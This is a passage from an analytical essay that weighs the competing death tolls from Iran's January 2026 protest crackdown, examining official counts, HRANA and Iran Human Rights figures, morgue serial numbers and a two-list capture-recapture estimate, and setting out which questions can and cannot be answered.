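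In step 4, the analyst checks whether each documented count is really a count, and the 3,428 is only partly one. DW's *Protests in Iran* (2026) describes it as the number of cases that Iran Human Rights had documented. The organisation's *At Least 3,428 Protesters Killed in Iran* (2026) shows that 3,379 of them came from sources in the Health Ministry, who said that around 3,500 people had died between 8 and 12 January, including members of the security forces. State media had reported at least 121 deaths among those forces, and 3,500 − 121 = 3,379. The result looks exact, but it is a rounded figure minus a minimum. HRANA later counted 214 dead from the security forces, and subtracting that number would have given 3,286. The 3,428 is still good evidence of thousands of deaths, but an analyst shouldn't rely on its last three digits or assume that every case has a name attached.

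The official count of 3,117 deaths can serve as a minimum, since the government had no obvious reason to invent any. The breakdown is much less reliable. The government described 2,427 of the dead as innocent people and guardians of order, and the other 690 as terrorists. Relatives told DW that before releasing the bodies, officials made them sign statements that the dead had belonged to the Basij, a pro-government militia. Such statements would move protesters from the second group to the first.

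HRANA's count is the most useful of these because the agency checked cases one by one. In *'Unprecedented mass killing'* (Walden, 2026), the agency describes comparing each video with independent reports of gunfire at the same place and time, and using landlines to reach its network inside Iran. Both HRANA and Iran Human Rights call their tolls minimums.

HRANA's updates are evidence against adding the 11,280 cases under investigation to its verified deaths and reporting a total of about 18,000. Between 28 January and 3 February, its verified total rose by 651, from 6,221, while the cases under investigation fell by 5,811, from 17,091. At most 651 of the cases that left the queue became verified deaths, so at least 5,160 left for some other reason. Some may have been duplicates, or people who turned out to be in detention. By 15 February, HRANA had 7,015 verified deaths and 11,744 cases under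 review, according to *Situation of human rights in the Islamic Republic of Iran in 2025* (Sato, 2026), a report by the UN special rapporteur on Iran. If one in nine of those cases were confirmed, the highest rate consistent with the earlier week's figures, the toll would be about 8,300. If all of them were, it would be about 18,800. The actual toll could be higher than either figure, because both leave out deaths that nobody reported to HRANA.

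### Where the highest claims came from

The claims of more than 30,000 deaths have few original sources. In *Where Did the 40,000 Iran Protests Death Toll Number Come From?*, Jamshidi traces most of them to Iran International and to Amir Parasta, an Iranian-born eye surgeon in Germany. Jamshidi, a law professor who opposes the US war on Iran, stresses that both sources support Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of the last shah. Analysts can weigh the dates and sourcing separately from that argument.

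On 13 January, Iran International announced at least 12,000 deaths after two days of reviewing information from officials, medics and families, but gave no figures from any of them. CBS followed with figures from two anonymous people, both relaying what others had told them. The one in Iran gave at least 12,000 and possibly 20,000, and the one in Washington gave 10,000 to 12,000. On 18 January, the *Sunday Times* printed Parasta's estimate of 16,500 to 18,000, drawn from contacts in eight eye hospitals and 16 emergency departments. By 25 January, Parasta's figure in *Time* was 30,000, and Iran International's new figure was 36,500. A report that carries Parasta's name, though Jamshidi could not confirm who wrote it, gives 33,130 as a conservative minimum. According to the report, eight people collected and checked the city tolls in about two weeks, during the shutdown.

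*Time* also cited two senior Health Ministry officials, and the *Guardian* cited a doctor with a separate group of colleagues. Both reports put the toll around or above 30,000. These sources strengthen the evidence if they are independent of Parasta's network and of each other, but nobody outside the newsrooms can tell whether they are. The ministry officials who spoke to Iran Human Rights gave a much lower figure, around 3,500 deaths between 8 and 12 January. The officials behind both figures could be honest if the ministry's register missed nine deaths in ten, but then the 30,000 must be an estimate and not a count.

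Jamshidi gives the speed with which the high claims appeared as a reason to doubt them. That is fair for a toll built from individual cases, as HRANA's was, but a government with a working register could total the deaths in days. The stronger objection is that none of these sources has published the records or the method behind its figure.

Two of the high figures depend on a borrowed reporting probability, the mistake in the example of the two districts. Iran Human Rights' *Iran Protests Death Toll* (2026) noted that the government had announced an average of only 12% of the executions the organisation recorded over five years. If it had announced the same share of protest deaths, the true toll could be around 25,000. Sato gives the share of executions announced in each recent year, and the result changes a great deal with the year chosen:

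| Share of executions announced | 3,117 divided by that share |
|---|---|
| 15% (2023) | about 20,800 |
| 10% (2024) | about 31,200 |
| 7% (2025) | about 44,500 |

Executions are also a poor guide to this case. The government blamed the January deaths on foreign-backed terrorists, so it had a motive to publicise some of them. The 3,117 also include members of its own security forces, whose deaths it had little reason to hide. The *Guardian*'s doctor reasoned similarly, starting from a judgement that registered deaths were less than 10% of the true number, based on hospitals the group knew, which may have been among the worst hit.

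These figures lost their attribution as they spread. The summary of *Country bulletin Iran* puts the estimated number of deaths at approximately 12,000 to 20,000 by mid-January, without naming a source. CBS got the same range from a single source in Iran, and the body of the bulletin attributes the 12,000 to Iran International. The Home Office used AI to help prepare the bulletin, and a human editor reviewed the AI's work. Whether AI or a person drafted the sentence, an asylum official who reads only the summary will mistake a contested claim for an established estimate. The bulletin does include a warning, rare in AI summaries, that an event it doesn't mention may still have happened.

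News reports can also get dates wrong. Salari's *Iran protests death toll could surpass 30,000, reports claim* places the bloodiest days on 18 and 19 January, ten days late, and dates the *Guardian*'s 27 January report to 7 January, before the killing it describes. A model that built a timeline from that article alone would record a second massacre. Logging dates from several sources, as step 2 requires, exposes the error.

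### The serial numbers at the morgue

Some of the best evidence came from the government's own broadcaster. On 18 January, state television visited the Kahrizak morgue south of Tehran to explain the numbers written on body bags. Its report confirmed that the morgue numbers bodies in order of arrival and starts again at 1 each year. Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking outlet, used this to count arrivals between two dates. A body that arrived on 7 January, before the crackdown, had the number 11,607, and a video from Kahrizak dated 9 January showed 12,554, a difference of 947 bodies.

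The system seems to work as described. The Iranian year begins in March, so 11,607 bodies by 7 January is about 40 a day. That is in line with the 40 to 50 a day that the broadcaster called normal and the average of 38 in the previous full year.

Ordinary deaths over two days would account for 80 to 100 of the 947 bodies. If number 11,607 arrived early on 7 January, the count also includes some of that day's ordinary deaths, which could account for another 40 to 50. That leaves roughly 800 to 870 extra bodies. The highest number visible in state television's footage is 12,166, which gives 559 bodies, more than 400 of them extra.

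The same evidence shows that a count from pictures can fall far short. Amnesty International counted at least 205 body bags in verified video from Kahrizak on 10 January, about a fifth of the number registered there by the evening of 9 January.

One morgue can't give a national toll, but it can show what each claimed toll implies. Taking 850 extra bodies:

| Claimed national toll | Share of the dead who had reached Kahrizak by 9 January |
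|---|---|
| 3,117 | 27% |
| 7,015 | 12% |
| 12,000 | 7% |
| 36,500 | 2% |

Tehran province has about a sixth of Iran's population. For the official toll to be right, Kahrizak must have received, within two days, a far larger share of all the dead than that. This is possible if the killing was concentrated around the capital, but UN investigators later found killings on a massive scale in every province. For the highest toll to be right, Kahrizak must have received very few of the dead. This is also possible, because most people shot on the night of 9 January would have arrived after the last number was filmed, and Sato received reports that doctors had to release bodies for burial without sending them for forensic examination.

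The national estimate depends heavily on these assumptions. If deaths followed population and every body from the province went to Kahrizak, 850 bodies there imply about 5,100 deaths nationwide. If the second night was as deadly as the first, the figure doubles to about 10,000, and if half the bodies never went to the morgue, it doubles again to about 20,000. None of the three assumptions is absurd, so the serial numbers cast doubt on the official toll but don't show which of the other estimates is right.

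A photograph of a body-bag label from 27 February, the day before the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, would help a great deal. At 40 bodies a day, the morgue's count would normally have reached about 13,650 by then, so the label would show how many extra bodies had arrived in all. Labels from other provincial morgues, if they use the same system, would show this for the rest of the country.

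Serial numbers can also be mistaken for counts. The head of Iran's forensic service suggested that Iran International arrived at its figure of 12,000 deaths by reading numbers such as 12,166 as a tally of people killed. The broadcaster denies this and says the figure came from officials. A model that extracts numbers from photographs could easily make such a mistake, and the remedy is to ask what the first number in the series was.

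### Two lists that hardly overlap

Iran International's *Thousands of protest deaths missing from Iran’s official tally* (2026) compares the government's list of 2,986 names with the 6,634 deaths that the broadcaster had compiled. Fewer than 100 people, it found, were on both. The two-list formula then gives

$$N > \frac{2{,}986 \times 6{,}634}{100} \approx 198{,}000$$

This is more than five times the highest claim anyone had made from sources inside Iran. The result is not credible, so at least one of the formula's assumptions, such as independence or correct matching, must have failed badly.

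The independence assumption almost certainly failed. A family that accepted the government's account, and perhaps a martyr's pension, had no reason to send a photograph to an opposition broadcaster, and a family that did send one might have refused to sign the government's papers. The lists favour opposite kinds of victims, so the estimate is too high. Matching may have failed too, since critics of the official list complained of errors and duplicated identities. If either list includes people who did not die, those entries lengthen it without adding to the overlap, which also raises the estimate.

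The overlap itself is the weakest number. Iran International counted it, and a small overlap supports its case that the government had hidden thousands of deaths. No independent match of the two lists seems to exist. The estimate changes enormously with the count:

| Names on both lists | Estimate from the formula |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 198,000 |
| 500 | about 39,600 |
| 1,000 | about 19,800 |
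| 2,000 | about 9,900 |

If an analyst chooses the row that gives a plausible total, that total reflects the analyst's own expectations and isn't an estimate. It would help if someone without a stake in the answer matched the records using fathers' names and dates and places of death, preferably without knowing which list each record came from. HRANA's verified cases could be the third list, though all three lists would still tend to miss people whose families are too frightened to talk to anyone.

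The lists can still be used to calculate a minimum death toll. If every entry is a real death and the overlap between the lists is right, together they contain at least 9,520 different people. If Iran International missed so many matches that its list already includes everyone on the official one, the total is 6,634. The minimum is therefore somewhere between those two figures, provided Iran International's entries are sound, which nobody outside the broadcaster has checked.

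### What investigators have found since

The war that began on 28 February interrupted the counting. The government shut down the internet again, and according to Jamshidi, HRANA and Iran Human Rights had published no new tolls for months. HRANA's total stayed at about 7,000 because its staff had turned to the war and their sources had lost their internet connections, so the unchanged total doesn't show that HRANA had found nearly everyone.

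The UN fact-finding mission reported in March that it could not reach a precise estimate, because of the scale of the killing, the shutdown and Iran's refusal to let it in. It did conclude that the shutdown had concealed a marked escalation in violence. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) summarises the mission's next report, published in September, which found that security forces killed people on a massive scale in all provinces, that at least 221 children were among the dead, and that many of the violations, including murder, amounted to crimes against humanity.

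The mission's chair, Sara Hossain, presented the report on 21 September in a speech included in UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026). The government's list had grown to 3,038 names, and Hossain said the mission believed the actual number might be significantly higher. The findings rest on satellite images, video, experts, Iranian government documents and interviews with 73 witnesses, and Hossain asked listeners to treat them as showing only part of the scale. Eight months after the killing, there was still no UN estimate of the total.

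The mission's standard of proof is "reasonable grounds to believe". Like the IPC's second label, it let investigators reach a firm finding about what had happened without settling on a number.

### False reassurance, inflated figures and "unknown"

An analyst who took 51 as the death toll on 9 January, or 3,117 in February, would have given false reassurance. This is most likely to harm people who need help but don't appear in any record, such as the wounded who stayed away from hospitals where security forces were arresting patients.

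Inflated figures do a different kind of harm. Jamshidi notes that President Trump spoke of 32,000 dead a few days before starting the war and later raised the number to 42,000 without explanation. Outsiders can't tell whether the figure influenced his decision. Jamshidi also argues that settling on a number too early will damage any later investigation. If a careful investigation finds 12,000 deaths, many Iranians will see a cover-up, and supporters of the government will see proof that its enemies lied, although 12,000 would be almost four times the official toll.

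Dismissing the high claims is also risky. Iran Human Rights stopped regular updates at 3,428 because it couldn't verify cases fast enough. Its director, Mahmood Amiry-Moghaddam, told Walden that figures above 36,000 were "absolutely realistic".

A model could avoid both errors by answering "unknown" every time, but the user would then learn nothing, and a government that cut the network to hide a massacre would get what it wanted. Sato warns against a related mistake. Many families would not let the rapporteur publish their testimony, and the report asks readers not to take that as a lack of evidence. "Unknown" is the right answer to some questions about January 2026 and the wrong answer to others:

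| Question, asked in early February 2026 | Answer | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Did security forces kill protesters in large numbers? | Almost certainly | Morgue serials, verified video and case-by-case counts |
| Did more than 3,117 people die? | Very likely | HRANA had verified more than twice as many |
| Did more than 10,000 die? | Likely | True if HRANA had verified fewer than 69% of the deaths |
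| Did more than 30,000 die? | Unknown | Would need HRANA to have verified fewer than 23% |

The probability words follow ICD 203, and the last three rows assume that few of HRANA's verified cases are mistakes. The third answer is a tipping point. After weeks of shutdown, with families under threat and a small team checking cases, it would be surprising if HRANA had already verified more than two thirds of the deaths. A share below 23% is quite possible, but the only evidence for it comes from people who have not shown how they reached their figures. The third answer could change in either direction if an outsider matched the lists or a late-February label from Kahrizak appeared.
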